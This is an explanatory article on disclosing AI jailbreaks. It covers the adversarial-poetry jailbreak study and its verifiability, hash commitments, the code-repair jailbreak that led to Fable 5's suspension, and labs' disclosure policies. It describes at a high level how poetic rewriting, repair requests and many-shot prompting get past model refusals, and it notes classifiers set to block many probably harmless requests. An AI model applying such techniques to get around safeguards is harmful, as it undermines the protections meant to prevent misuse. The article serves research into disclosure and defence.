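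A vendor may also say it won't fix the flaw. When this has happened, Project Zero has published the details right away, because it sees no reason to keep something secret if the vendor doesn't consider it a security problem. It found that vendors assessed its reports more carefully as a result. If researchers applied this rule to vendors that exclude jailbreaks from their programs, they would publish many prompts immediately. That seems fair if a prompt makes a chatbot swear, but if it produces weapons advice, the vendor's refusal to fix it doesn't make it less dangerous to other people.

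If a vendor doesn't reply, the deadline mainly frees the researcher to tell customers and regulators that the flaw exists and that the company did not respond. The publicity may also reach someone at the company who never saw the email. Mindgard may bring in a coordinator such as CERT/CC before disclosing the flaw, which gives the vendor another chance to respond.

### Attacks already in use

Secrecy does users little good once attackers are using a flaw, so Google shortens the deadline to seven days. Google extended Project Zero's deadlines in 10 of 2,103 cases, including four on the seven-day schedule.

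Mindgard's provision for limited defensive guidance suits jailbreaks better than publishing everything early. If a jailbreak is spreading through a private forum, the researcher can immediately describe the type of attack and what to look for in a system's logs, without showing the prompt to the public outside the forum. The researcher should send the vendor the exact text the same day.

An embargo can also fail after everyone has agreed to it. According to The Decoder, Hyunwoo Kim arranged a five-day embargo in 2026 so that Linux distributors could prepare patches for a flaw called Dirty Frag. Within hours, other people who had independently found the same class of flaw published it. No distributor had a patch ready, and Microsoft confirmed attacks within 24 hours. A researcher can prepare for this by writing the general part and the defensive advice on the first day of the embargo, so both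 can be published if the secret gets out.

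## How can anyone check a finding whose details are withheld?

When an attack's prompts are private, readers can't repeat the test and have to trust the researcher's account. The attack may be weaker than the researcher believes, and an alarming result attracts attention whether or not it is right. Readers can check some of the claims in a well-known 2025 study of attacks written as poetry, but they need help to check others.

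### The adversarial poetry study

*Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues, November 2025) reports that chatbots often answer harmful requests written as poems. The researchers worked at Icaro Lab, a joint project of Sapienza University of Rome and the company DEXAI. They wrote 20 poems by hand, in English and Italian, and sent each one once to 25 models from nine companies, with no follow-up messages. The models gave unsafe answers 62% of the time. GPT-5 nano gave none, while Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an unsafe answer to every poem.

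Those 20 poems might have been unusually effective, so the researchers also had a language model turn 1,200 harmful requests from an MLCommons safety benchmark into verse. The share of unsafe answers rose from 8.08% for the original requests to 43.07% for the verse. DeepSeek's models gave unsafe answers to 72% of the verse requests and Anthropic's to 5%.

The researchers withheld the real poems and published a harmless one instead. They told WIRED that the verse was too dangerous to share and that the method was "probably easier than one might think" (*Poems Can Trick AI Into Helping You Make a Nuclear Weapon*, 2025). Farrant (2025), in *Poetry can trick AI chatbots into ignoring safety rules, new research shows*, reports that the researchers contacted all the companies before publication and offered them the full dataset. Only Anthropic had responded by December 1, saying it was reviewing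 the study.

If the method is that easy, withholding 20 poems mainly stops people who would only copy and paste, since the paper's title already reveals the main idea. The secrecy also became part of the story. Landymore's headline, *AI Researchers Say They've Invented Incantations Too Dangerous to Release*, is about the secrecy and gives no success rates.

MLex describes DEXAI as an AI safety evaluation company and reports that the researchers used their results to argue that leading AI companies fall short of EU standards. A company that evaluates AI safety may gain business if people think existing tests are inadequate. This is a good reason to want an outside check, though it doesn't make the results wrong.

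### What readers can check without the poems

The paper breaks down the 62% figure by model and by poem, and both sets of numbers average 62%. Other figures are inconsistent. The abstract says verse raised success rates by up to 18 times, while the introduction says up to three times. The overall increase was about fivefold, and only one model, Qwen3-Max, came close to an 18-fold increase. The text puts the Claude models at 45% to 55% on the handwritten poems, but the table shows 10% to 45%. The introduction says people checked 5% of all outputs, but the methods section describes 600 of about 60,000, which is 1%.

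These slips don't change the headline rates. But they suggest hasty editing, and readers can't check the models' answers to see whether the researchers were more careful with the data.

WIRED wrote that the method worked on all 25 models to some degree, but the tables show that GPT-5 nano resisted all 20 handwritten poems. They also show that in the larger experiment, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to verse than to prose.

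It is harder to tell how harmful the answers were. Three AI judges labeled each answer safe or unsafe, and the majority decided. The judges were told to label an answer unsafe if it went along with a harmful request, so a vague but willing answer could count as much as one that gave working instructions. Maple and colleagues cite research showing that such yes-or-no scoring can overstate an attack's success. In their own benchmark, AI judges tended to label safe answers unsafe.

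Bisconti and colleagues acknowledge this tendency but conclude that their rates are probably a lower bound because they labeled conservatively. But if the judges overcounted unsafe answers, the true rates would be lower than reported. The researchers do report strong agreement between the judges and the people who checked the 600 outputs. An outside specialist could learn more by reading a sample of the answers, as SecureBio's biologist did for Barton-Cooper.

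WIRED also criticized the researchers' explanation of why poetry works, calling it "a pretty way to say that Icaro Labs doesn't know". The researchers acknowledge in the paper that they do not identify which features of a poem matter. The lack of an explanation doesn't undermine the measured rates, but it leaves readers with one less way to judge whether the effect is plausible.

### Repeating the study

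Icaro Lab repeated the comparison on Qwen3-14B, a model that anyone can download. *Metaphor Is Not All Attention Needs* (Sorokoletova, Giarrusso and colleagues, 2026) reports unsafe answers to 10.44% of prose requests and 46.92% of verse requests. This time people checked all the outputs, so errors by the AI judges are less of a concern. The researchers again declined to release a reusable set of attacks. The result supports the original finding, but it covers one model and comes from the same lab.

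*Adversarial Humanities Benchmark* (Galisai, Cifani and colleagues, 2026), from the same lab, is weaker evidence about poetry. It tested 31 models with five other ways of rewriting harmful requests, and reported that the success rate rose from 3.84% to 55.75%. The judges were told to label an answer unsafe whenever they were uncertain, which is sensible for a safety filter but inflates a measured success rate. This rule probably also exaggerates the difference between plain and rewritten requests, since a literary request is more likely to get an ambiguous answer.

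In May 2026, a New York Times article carried by The Indian Express said the researchers had used poetic language to trick 31 AI systems. That number matches the benchmark study, but none of that study's five methods was poetry, so the article may have combined the two findings.

Icaro Lab has also become more open. In January, *From Adversarial Poetry to Adversarial Tales* (2026) said that the lab would describe its template only at a high level and not release its prompts or the models' outputs. The code for the benchmark that followed in April is public. Inspect Evals, a UK government library of AI tests, lists the benchmark under *AHB* and specifies a fixed version, so two teams can be sure they are running the same test. This makes the lab's claims much easier to check, but it carries the usual risks of making a set of attacks public.

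An independent team could test the original claim by writing its own poems. A similar increase would be better evidence for the general claim than rerunning the original 20 poems, because it would show that the effect doesn't depend on those particular poems. A negative result would be harder to interpret, since the new poems might be worse. Checking the 62% figure itself would require the original poems.

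### Showing the evidence to someone else

The simplest solution is to give the withheld details to qualified people who ask, as Barton-Cooper and Owiredu-Ashley offered to do. A recipient can rerun the attack and read the answers. Everyone else benefits only if the recipient publishes a conclusion. A researcher who chooses the recipients can also avoid likely critics.

A vendor's confirmation is persuasive because vendors have little reason to admit a flaw that doesn't exist. Both companies that the UK's AISI notified reproduced its attack, which is strong evidence that the attack worked on their systems. Most companies in the poetry study had not responded when Farrant wrote, and readers can learn much less from their silence. A vendor can also accept that an attack works but dispute how serious it is, as happened with the Fable 5 jailbreak.

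A trusted third party can test a claim without the vendor's help. Anthropic has six outside security firms check flaws that its Claude models find in open-source software. By November 2, 2026, the firms had reviewed 6,376 findings and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%.

That figure covers only a sixth of the 37,966 candidates the models found. Anthropic also reported 3,225 findings to software maintainers without this review and warns that some may be false. It considers the number of patches a more reliable measure of impact, though a slow one. By its count, maintainers had patched 629 of the 5,087 reported flaws. A third party checking a jailbreak would need both someone who can run the attack and a specialist who can judge the model's answers.

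MLCommons keeps a full record so that a reviewer can check its results. Maple and colleagues recommend saving the test settings, timestamps, exact model versions, prompts, outputs and scores, and showing them to authorized reviewers under controlled conditions. A reviewer could then check whether the published rates follow from the recorded answers, and whether the judges labeled those answers correctly. The reviewer could also rerun the attacks on the same versions, because all eight models in the benchmark are downloadable.

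In one of the controlled reviews so far, an MLCommons member organization examined how the attacks were implemented. That is a real check, but a member is less independent than an outsider. Maple and colleagues also suggest timestamped submissions, which could settle disputes and protect a researcher's credit for a discovery.

### Committing to a secret report

A researcher can prove that a report existed on a certain date without showing it to anyone. This method, called a hash commitment, uses a hash function, a public formula that turns a file of any length into a short fingerprint. The same file always gives the same fingerprint, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to work backward from the fingerprint to the file.

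1. The researcher finishes the report, including the prompts, the results and the model versions.
2. A computer generates a long random value, which the researcher keeps secret.
3. The researcher joins the random value to the report, computes the fingerprint of the two together, and publishes it somewhere that records the date independently, such as a public mailing list.
4. Later, the researcher reveals the report and the random value, either to the public or to a reviewer.
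5. Anyone who has both can compute the fingerprint again and compare it with the published one.

If the report matches the published fingerprint, the researcher had exactly this report by the date the fingerprint was published. To cheat, the researcher would need two different reports with the same fingerprint. With SHA-3-512, a standard hash function that produces a 512-bit fingerprint, finding such a pair would take about 2^256 attempts, far more than any computer could make.

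The random value stops outsiders from guessing the report's contents. If a researcher commits to a one-line notice that names one of eight vendors and one of the 17 mechanisms in MLCommons's taxonomy, there are only 136 possible notices. Without the random value, anyone who knows the format could compute all 136 fingerprints and see which one matches. Adding a 256-bit random value would force them to try up to 2^256 values for each notice.

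The fingerprint does not show that the attack works. A researcher could commit to an invented prompt and results, and the fingerprints would still match. The researcher could also commit to ten contradictory reports and later reveal only the one that turned out to be right, so readers need to know about all of the researcher's commitments.

A commitment is still useful for a jailbreak that may never become public. If a lab published a fingerprint of its prompts along with its paper, a reviewer who received the prompts a year later could confirm that the lab hadn't changed them since. The lab could also commit to the prompts and the full results separately, then reveal only the results.

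### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes hash commitments for unpatched software flaws that Claude Mythos Preview and its other models have found. Its public ledger had 7,349 entries on November 2, 2026. Each entry contains a SHA-3-512 hash of the details of one finding that Anthropic has reported or plans to report.

Anthropic reveals more about a flaw as disclosure proceeds. Before Anthropic notifies the software's maintainer, the flaw's entry shows only the fingerprint and a commitment date. Once Anthropic has sent the report, the entry also shows its status, the discovery date and any severity ratings. The project's name and the type of flaw appear only when the disclosure period ends. Outsiders can then check the published details against the fingerprint.

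If Anthropic withdraws a finding, its fingerprint and date stay in the ledger with a note that it was withdrawn. This makes it harder to publish many speculative claims and quietly delete the bad ones.

The dates are less reliable than the fingerprints because they come from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day Anthropic computed or first listed the fingerprint. To prove that a commitment existed on a given day, an outsider would need an independent copy of the ledger from that day. Anthropic's description of the entries also doesn't mention a random value, which would prevent outsiders from guessing the text and checking the guess against the fingerprint. A long technical report would be very hard to guess even without one, but a short entry in a standard format might not be.

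The ledger can therefore show that Anthropic did not rewrite a finding after committing to it. Readers have to look to the outside firms and the patches for evidence that the flaws are real.

### Test prompts that the vendor never sees

Researchers sometimes withhold prompts from the vendor too, as Transluce's policy allows. They can then test whether a fix also works on attacks the vendor has not seen.

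Suppose a researcher has 100 prompts that use the same jailbreak. The researcher sends a random 50 to the vendor, keeps the other 50 secret, and writes 50 harmless requests in the same style. The table gives invented results for three kinds of fix.

| | Success with the prompts sent to the vendor | Success with the secret prompts | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 60% | 60% | 4% |
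| The vendor blocks the examples | 2% | 54% | 4% |
| The vendor blocks the whole style | 2% | 4% | 70% |
| The vendor fixes the class of flaw | 2% | 6% | 6% |

Without the secret prompts, the first fix would look as good as the third. The harmless requests reveal the second fix, which for poetry would be a chatbot that refuses most poems. Maple and colleagues found that three of the five larger models they tested gave fewer unsafe answers under attack than to the plain requests. One explanation they raise is that the models recognized the form of a jailbreak and refused the prompt regardless of what it asked for. Maple and colleagues recommend reading safety scores alongside measures of capability because "a system that does nothing is vacuously safe".

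MLCommons's main safety benchmark, AILuminate, has more than 24,000 prompts in each language, split between a public practice set and a private set for official tests. Developers can use the practice set to find problems, but they can't train on the prompts that determine their grade. Maple and colleagues cite research that found most public benchmarks lose their value almost immediately. Some researchers regenerate their prompts instead of keeping them secret, so that training on the old ones raises a model's score less.

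A secret set of test prompts may not stay secret once a researcher uses it on a commercial model. The prompts pass through the vendor's servers, and the vendor could save them and train on them, so the researcher may get only one or two fair tests from each set. Downloadable models avoid this problem because the researcher can run them privately.

Withholding prompts can also slow the repair if the secret half includes a variant the vendor needs to see. A reasonable compromise is for researchers to hand over the rest after the first retest and write new prompts for the next one. Icaro Lab offered companies its full dataset, so it would need new poems to test any company that accepted.

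A vendor that fails the retest may complain that the researcher wrote harder prompts after seeing the fix. The researcher can prevent this by publishing a fingerprint of the secret half of the prompts before sending the vendor the other half, and later showing the secret half to a reviewer both sides trust.

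## What happens when a government acts on a jailbreak report?

In June 2026 the US government acted on a jailbreak report that very few people could check. The government's order led Anthropic to switch off Claude Fable 5, then its most capable public model, for every user. Researchers deciding what to publish had mostly weighed how much a report would help attackers against how much it would help defenders. They now also have to consider that everyone may lose access to the model because of a report.

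### From launch to return

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both use the same underlying model, which is exceptionally good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic gave Fable 5 strong safeguards. Mythos 5 has fewer safeguards, and Anthropic offered it only to a small group of trusted partners.

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who uses the pseudonym Pliny the Liberator claimed on X to have broken through Fable 5's restrictions, and posted screenshots of answers and what appeared to be the model's internal instructions. In SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*, an Anthropic spokesperson replied that some of the answers had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. Anthropic also said that its main protection against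 the worst misuse is a set of separate classifiers, which stay on even when a user talks the model out of a refusal.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, had found a different way past the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon promptly told Anthropic. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, brought up the finding during a call with White House officials about something else. The officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, and he did so the same day.

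That version comes from two people familiar with Amazon, and other accounts conflict with it. In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger thezvi quotes a Financial Times report that Jassy raised broader concerns about advanced models. He also cites an anonymous source who said the White House had asked Amazon to test Fable 5. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that at least five other companies called officials that Thursday evening or Friday morning. So it is unclear whether Amazon volunteered its finding or was answering a request.

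On Friday, June 12, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 1 p.m., the government gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down, an Anthropic source told Axios. At 5:21 p.m., the Commerce Department sent a letter requiring a license before any foreign national, anywhere in the world, could use either model. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had disabled both models for everyone. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the order meant the model could not stay available, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick answered "That's the point," according to a Wall Street Journal report that thezvi quotes.

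The government let some US organizations use Mythos 5 again on June 26 and lifted the controls on June 30. Fable 5 returned on July 1.

### Who could see what

| Information | Who had it first | When the public got it |
|---|---|---|
| Pliny's screenshots | Pliny | Soon after the June 9 launch |
| Amazon's full report | Amazon, then Anthropic, US officials and one outside expert | Amazon kept it private |
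| A broad description of Amazon's technique | The same people | June 12, from Anthropic |
| Amazon's test setup and the wording of the request | The same people | By June 15, from the outside expert |
| Results for weaker models, listed by name | Anthropic | June 30, apart from a few named earlier |

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complained that the government's letter gave no specific details of the security concern and that officials had supplied only "verbal evidence" of a jailbreak. The company had reviewed a report that it believed, but did not know, was the basis for the order.

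The outside expert was Katie Moussouris, the bug bounty pioneer who has criticized NDAs. Anthropic sent her the report and asked for her opinion. She published it in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, on the website of Luta Security, the security company she runs.

Amazon's technique was an ordinary request to repair faulty code, so its general idea is hard to separate from its operational detail, and a precise description is enough to reproduce the attack. Moussouris printed the exact words because the argument that they were harmless depended on them. This carried little risk because Fable 5 was offline. The suspension was very expensive, but it worked like an embargo, giving Anthropic time before Fable 5 returned to train a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases.

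### How dangerous was Amazon's finding?

Amazon's researchers gave Fable 5 open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code with flaws they had planted. The model refused to review the code for security problems but agreed to repair it. The researchers then took several manual steps to turn its answers into scripts that tested the repairs. Anthropic adds that in one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw.

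Moussouris considered this the everyday work of defenders, who need a model to find a bug, fix it and confirm that the fix holds. She said removing this ability would make the model worse at defense. She also told The Atlantic that Anthropic was not paying for her opinion, according to a passage quoted by Willison (2026).

Anthropic's main argument was that the jailbreak gave attackers nothing new. When Anthropic repeated Amazon's tests, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 found the same vulnerabilities. All eight other models it tried on the single exploit could reproduce it, including the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic did accept that the technique had got past a safeguard. It had set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably harmless, as a safety margin, and said Amazon's technique fell within that margin.

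Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, had spoken with technical staff involved in the dispute and also thought the findings were not unique to Anthropic's models. Nearly 150 security leaders signed an open letter he organized against the controls, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders*. However, Moussouris wrote that the colleagues who signed had not read Amazon's report. Their signatures are good evidence that defenders wanted the models back, but they add little evidence about how dangerous the jailbreak was.

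David Sacks, a technology adviser to President Trump, made the fullest public case for the government. He described Fable 5 as Mythos behind a set of guardrails, and noted that Anthropic itself had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026). Sacks considered a bypass that let someone operate such a weapon serious almost by definition. He said the government had asked Amodei to fix the jailbreak or withdraw the model, and that Amodei had refused. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to resolve the problem, according to Axios' *They screwed us* (2026).

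Another official told Axios that the government did not regard other companies' models as national security threats because none surpassed the bar set by Mythos. This helps explain why Anthropic's comparison with weaker models persuaded so few officials. Anthropic was describing what the jailbreak had produced, while the officials were worried about what else it might make the model do. They had some reason to worry. As Kahn (2026) points out in *Fix this code*, a model has to find a vulnerability before it can repair it, so an attacker could learn from the repair too.

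The blogger thezvi compares the officials' position to alarm at finding a bear outside its cage, even if it has eaten only two flowers so far. The post argues that the jailbreak did not in fact release a dangerous capability, and proposes an experiment to settle the question. Testers would choose real, unpatched software in which Mythos had found and exploited a flaw that GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 could not. Someone who did not know where the flaw was would then try to attack the software using Fable 5 and Amazon's technique, while others tried with the weaker models. If the person using Fable 5 did no better than the others, the jailbreak would have added nothing.

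The public evidence points to a minor jailbreak. The flaws in Amazon's report were already known or deliberately planted, people did much of the work by hand, and a small model could write the same exploit. Anthropic's published comparison covers only those flaws, so it doesn't show whether the technique could do more. Officials had reason to ask whether it could, but they published no evidence that it did.

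The repair was also odd, because the new classifier passes requests it blocks from Fable 5 to Opus 4.8, which by Anthropic's own account could find the same vulnerabilities. The change therefore closes one route to Fable 5's abilities, but what Amazon had obtained is still available. Anthropic concedes that the classifier also flags harmless coding and debugging requests more often, roughly as Moussouris had predicted.

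### Why this report led to a ban

The government probably had other reasons to act besides the jailbreak. *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites a person familiar with the matter who said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic replied that the White House had not mentioned this in their talks about the jailbreak. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the National Security Agency was pushing for emergency export controls even before Fable 5 came out. Officials had lost trust in Anthropic after it gave about 50 more organizations access to Mythos. Anthropic was also in a bitter dispute with the Pentagon over how the military could use its models.

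A more serious finding about another company's model had a very different result. According to OpenAI's own documentation, cited in Penligent's *GPT-5.6 SOL Jailbreaks and Agentic Cyber Risk*, the UK's AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks of GPT-5.6 in every round of testing before launch. Some took only hours to develop. OpenAI reproduced and mitigated the reported attacks before release, so no users lost a model they relied on. But OpenAI then released GPT-5.6 in stages, and Techzine suggests the Fable 5 episode scared it into doing so.

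A researcher therefore can't predict a government's response from severity alone. The response also depends on whether the model is already public, how much officials trust the vendor, and who reports the jailbreak. None of the main accounts of the order give Pliny's public claim as a reason. Amazon made its claim privately, but its chief executive could speak to the treasury secretary. Most independent researchers lack that access, so they are less likely to prompt a ban on their own, though their findings could still lead to one if a better-connected company passed them on.

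If a jailbreak report can take a company's best model off the market, its competitors also have a new reason to look for jailbreaks and describe them in alarming terms. There is no evidence that Amazon did this, and it had a lot to lose, with at least $13 billion invested in Anthropic. But a government that receives a report from a vendor's competitor should have someone else repeat the test.

### Researchers after the ban

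0DIN, which pays for jailbreak reports, already held 11 unpublished jailbreaks for Fable 5 when Amazon's made the news. 0DIN concluded that a "single published jailbreak can move markets and governments", but Amazon had not published its jailbreak. Researchers who keep a finding out of public view may therefore not avoid a ban.

Pliny seems to have drawn a similar lesson. Pliny usually publishes at once, but on July 24, three weeks after Fable 5 returned, Pliny announced a universal jailbreak and withheld the method, partly to protect the public's access to AI models. Pliny cited the political climate and a fear of more model bans.

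Withholding the method may not stop a government from acting on a jailbreak report. In June officials acted on the news that a jailbreak existed and on a demonstration of what it could do, without waiting for it to become public. Pliny's claim of a universal jailbreak is more alarming than Amazon's claim of a narrow one. If officials took Pliny's announcement seriously, withholding the method would not reassure them, and outsiders could not repeat the attack to show that it was weaker than it sounded. Anthropic could at least examine the answers Pliny posted in June and dispute them one by one.

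One person's stated reasons don't show how researchers in general have responded. Stamos and other security leaders worry more that vendors might remove useful abilities from their models to avoid punishment. Vendors also have a stronger motive to keep jailbreaks quiet than before June, because an NDA might now protect a company from losing its main product for three weeks, not just from embarrassment.

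### Silence, private notice or public evidence

The argument for not reporting a jailbreak is that a ban hurts many people. Anthropic said it had deployed Fable 5 to hundreds of millions of people. The order also took Mythos 5 away from partners who were using it to find and repair flaws in important software. It risked shutting out AISI, one of the teams that test Anthropic's safeguards, and the US refused Prime Minister Keir Starmer's request to exempt British citizens and companies. If a jailbreak only produces what weaker models already offer, a researcher could reasonably decide that reporting it isn't worth the risk of a ban.

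But a jailbreak still exists if researchers stay silent about it, and 0DIN's collection shows that others were finding ways to jailbreak Fable 5 at the same time. If attackers later used a jailbreak that researchers had kept to themselves, the government would have a much better reason to withdraw the model. Silence is hardest to defend for serious jailbreaks, which are also the most likely to cause a ban.

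Reporting a jailbreak privately is better, although Amazon did so and the ban still followed. Researchers can no longer assume a private report will stay with the vendor. Since June, Anthropic has promised to notify the government of significant jailbreaks. The government is also setting up a clearinghouse for vulnerabilities under a June 2 executive order, and Axios expects it to handle jailbreak reports.

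A researcher should write the private report so that an official can understand it without the researcher's help. It should state near the top whether the flaws were real or planted, how much of the work people did by hand, whether weaker models could do the same, and what nobody has tested yet. Anthropic's severity scale offers common terms for such comparisons.

Good evidence that a jailbreak is narrow may still fail to persuade officials. Amazon's researchers had tested an Opus model alongside Fable 5, and Amodei told officials directly that the bypass was narrow. The officials were unmoved because they felt Amazon had given them "proof", according to IAPP's summary of Politico's reporting. One official called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours".

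Public evidence at least lets other people contest the decision. In June, Anthropic, which had the most to lose, gave the first public description of the jailbreak. The second came from an expert Anthropic had chosen, whom the administration dismissed as a "radical Democrat", according to Axios. Amazon declined to discuss what it had told the government. If Amazon had published even a one-page summary on June 12, with its results for each model, the public would not have had to rely only on Anthropic or the government to learn what the test had found.

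A reviewer that both sides already trusted would also have helped. CAISI, the government's AI testing center, could have run the experiment with unpatched software before the order or during the first days of the suspension, and published the result without the prompts. CAISI is part of the department that issued the order. It later tested Fable 5's old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that they were extraordinarily strong.

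Clear evidence will sometimes favor taking a model offline. If a researcher finds a universal jailbreak that gives strangers the full abilities of Mythos, a temporary shutdown may be the right response, and the researcher shouldn't play down the danger to prevent it. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases if it uses a transparent process based on technical facts. A researcher can contribute those facts by preparing the general part of the write-up, including the comparison with weaker models, before sending the private report. If officials act on the report early, the researcher can publish the general part the same day.

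## How do AI labs publish and withhold their own security findings?

AI labs receive reports of attacks and also do their own attack research. They look for jailbreaks, use their models to find flaws in other people's software, and have begun to find weaknesses in cryptography. They face the same choices about what to publish as independent researchers do, but they have more at stake because a finding can advertise a lab's model or embarrass the lab.

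### Jailbreaks

In April 2024 Anthropic published *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, about a class of jailbreak that became practical once models could read very long texts. The attack worked on Anthropic's own models and on several competitors'. Before publishing the method and measurements of how often it worked, Anthropic shared the details in confidence with academics and rival developers and added some defenses to its own systems.

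Anthropic wanted more people working on the flaw because it was hard to fix. It also thought that others would soon find such a simple technique, and that the models of the time could not yet help anyone cause a catastrophe. That last reason for publishing is much weaker now that labs sell models as capable as Claude Fable 5.

The advance briefing fits a proposal in Anthropic's *Reporting structure for vulnerabilities* that developers have a regular process for telling each other about significant risks and how to reduce them.

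In June 2026, Anthropic described the Fable 5 jailbreak only in broad terms. OpenAI acknowledged the jailbreaks that the UK's AISI had found in GPT-5.6. In both cases, outsiders had found the jailbreaks and a government already knew about them, so the companies would have struggled to keep them secret. It is much harder to know what labs do with jailbreaks that only their own staff have found.

### Flaws in other people's software

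Anthropic and OpenAI have both published rules for reporting the flaws they find in software that others maintain. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* sets deadlines, unlike OpenAI's *Outbound coordinated disclosure policy* (2025).

| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Normal deadline | 30 days for critical and high severity, 45 for the rest, or the release of a patch if that comes first | None |
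| Extension | 14 days on request, if the maintainer is making progress | – |
| If attackers are using the flaw | 7 days, plus 7 more if the maintainer is working on a fix | May publish |
| If the maintainer doesn't respond | Contacts an outside coordinator after 15 days and publishes at the deadline | May publish, or tell an agency such as CISA |
| Full technical details after a patch | Usually 30 days later | Not stated |

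Anthropic's new deadlines apply to flaws it reports from January 1, 2027, and earlier reports keep the old 90-day limit. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic Cuts Disclosure Deadline to 30 Days For Serious Bugs*, the company made the change because disclosure rules had assumed that fixes take as long as human programmers need and that nobody else was likely to find the same flaw, and it thinks "neither assumption holds today".

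Anthropic's own records slightly support the second point. In *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, Garrity found several flaws that maintainers seemed to have patched before Anthropic reported them. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells data about vulnerabilities.

Anthropic can adjust its deadlines for unusually complex repairs, and it will agree on a separate timetable for critical infrastructure or for a flaw that requires a change to a technical standard. It generally accepts the maintainer's severity rating. A maintainer who rates a flaw "medium" instead of "high" gets 15 more days, which gives busy maintainers a reason to rate flaws too low.

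OpenAI left its disclosure timelines open-ended because it expects its models to find more complex bugs, which may take longer to resolve properly. It usually publishes only with the maintainer's consent, but it may publish without it if it thinks a vendor has not acted diligently or considers disclosure essential to the public interest. Overworked maintainers will probably prefer this policy, though outsiders can't tell when a fix is overdue if there is no fixed deadline.

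### One patch for every eight reports

By November 2, 2026, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws in 680 open-source projects and knew of patches for 629, or about one in eight. Atlantic Council's *New AI models are pushing open-source security to its limits* cites 97 patches for 1,596 reports on Anthropic's dashboard in June. The share of flaws with a known patch has since doubled, but the number without one has risen from 1,499 to 4,458. At the rate they patched flaws between June and November, maintainers would need more than three years to clear the backlog even if Anthropic reported no more.

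The backlog is probably less dangerous than it looks. Some reports are recent, and some may be wrong, since most went out without an independent check. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that some of the November totals were lower than October's because many reported findings turned out to be duplicates.

Anthropic's deadlines also don't cover findings that no person has reviewed. Outside firms had confirmed 1,862 of the reported flaws, and at least 1,233 of those had no known fix, since there were only 629 known patches in total. Maintainers may patch some of these in time, but if they patched none, a strict deadline would make public 13 times as many unpatched flaws as Project Zero published in its first 11 years.

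A deadline helps when a company has the staff to fix a flaw but would rather do something else. It helps much less when a few volunteers already have more reports than they can handle. Maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of Anthropic's reports, or 71%, so they had at least seen most of them.

When Anthropic has many findings for one project, it tries to avoid the problem by agreeing with the project on a pace for reporting them. Suppose it has found 40 serious flaws in a project whose maintainers can fix five a month. If it reports all 40 at once, 35 will still be unfixed when the 30 days run out. If it reports five a month, the maintainers can meet every deadline, but they won't hear about the last five flaws for seven months, and an attacker may find those first.

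Anthropic's deadline limits how long it keeps a flaw secret after reporting it, but not how long it can wait before reporting it. The outside firms have confirmed 4,147 findings that they have not yet sent to maintainers. Some of these are already known or not worth fixing, but Anthropic says many real bugs are waiting because it lacks the capacity to report them. HiddenLayer's policy would not allow such a wait, because its deadline runs from the day of discovery.

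It is also unclear how much Anthropic would publish about an unpatched flaw at the deadline. Garrity thought an earlier version of the policy contradicted itself, because in it Anthropic promised both to share details as soon as a patch came out and to wait 45 days before publishing them. The current version has the same two clauses with shorter times. They are consistent if Anthropic means to publish a general description first and the "full technical details" later, but the second clause applies only once there is a patch, so it doesn't cover an unpatched flaw.

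The dashboard suggests that Anthropic may publish a lot. When a flaw's disclosure period ends, anyone can download the record behind its fingerprint. The record includes the steps for reproducing the flaw, but only a fingerprint of the demonstration code. If the flaw is still unpatched at the deadline, Anthropic could publish the project's name and the type of flaw, and withhold the steps until there is a fix.

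So far Anthropic has been reluctant to enforce its deadlines. In June, Garrity counted ten flaws that had passed the 90-day limit and were still secret, with 168 more due within a month. In November, Anthropic gave maintainers another 30 days for serious flaws that were already past the limit. In practice, its policy may be closer to OpenAI's than it appears in the table. But Garrity could notice the delay only because Anthropic had set a limit and published the dates.

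### Cryptography: what Anthropic published

Anthropic had already published two attacks on cryptography in July, in *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026). One seriously weakened HAWK, a proposed digital signature method. The other improved on known attacks against a deliberately shortened version of AES, the most widely used cipher of its type. Anthropic told HAWK's designers in June and gave government and industry advance copies. Neither attack affected any system in use, so publishing them carried less immediate risk than publishing many-shot jailbreaking, which worked on models in use at the time.

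On November 30, Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography, which protects data with hard mathematical problems about grids of points in many dimensions. Governments want organizations to adopt it because a large quantum computer could break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, which protect most internet traffic. The main paper describes an attack that would run on a quantum computer and applies to structured lattices, whose regular patterns make encryption more efficient. Two US standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices.

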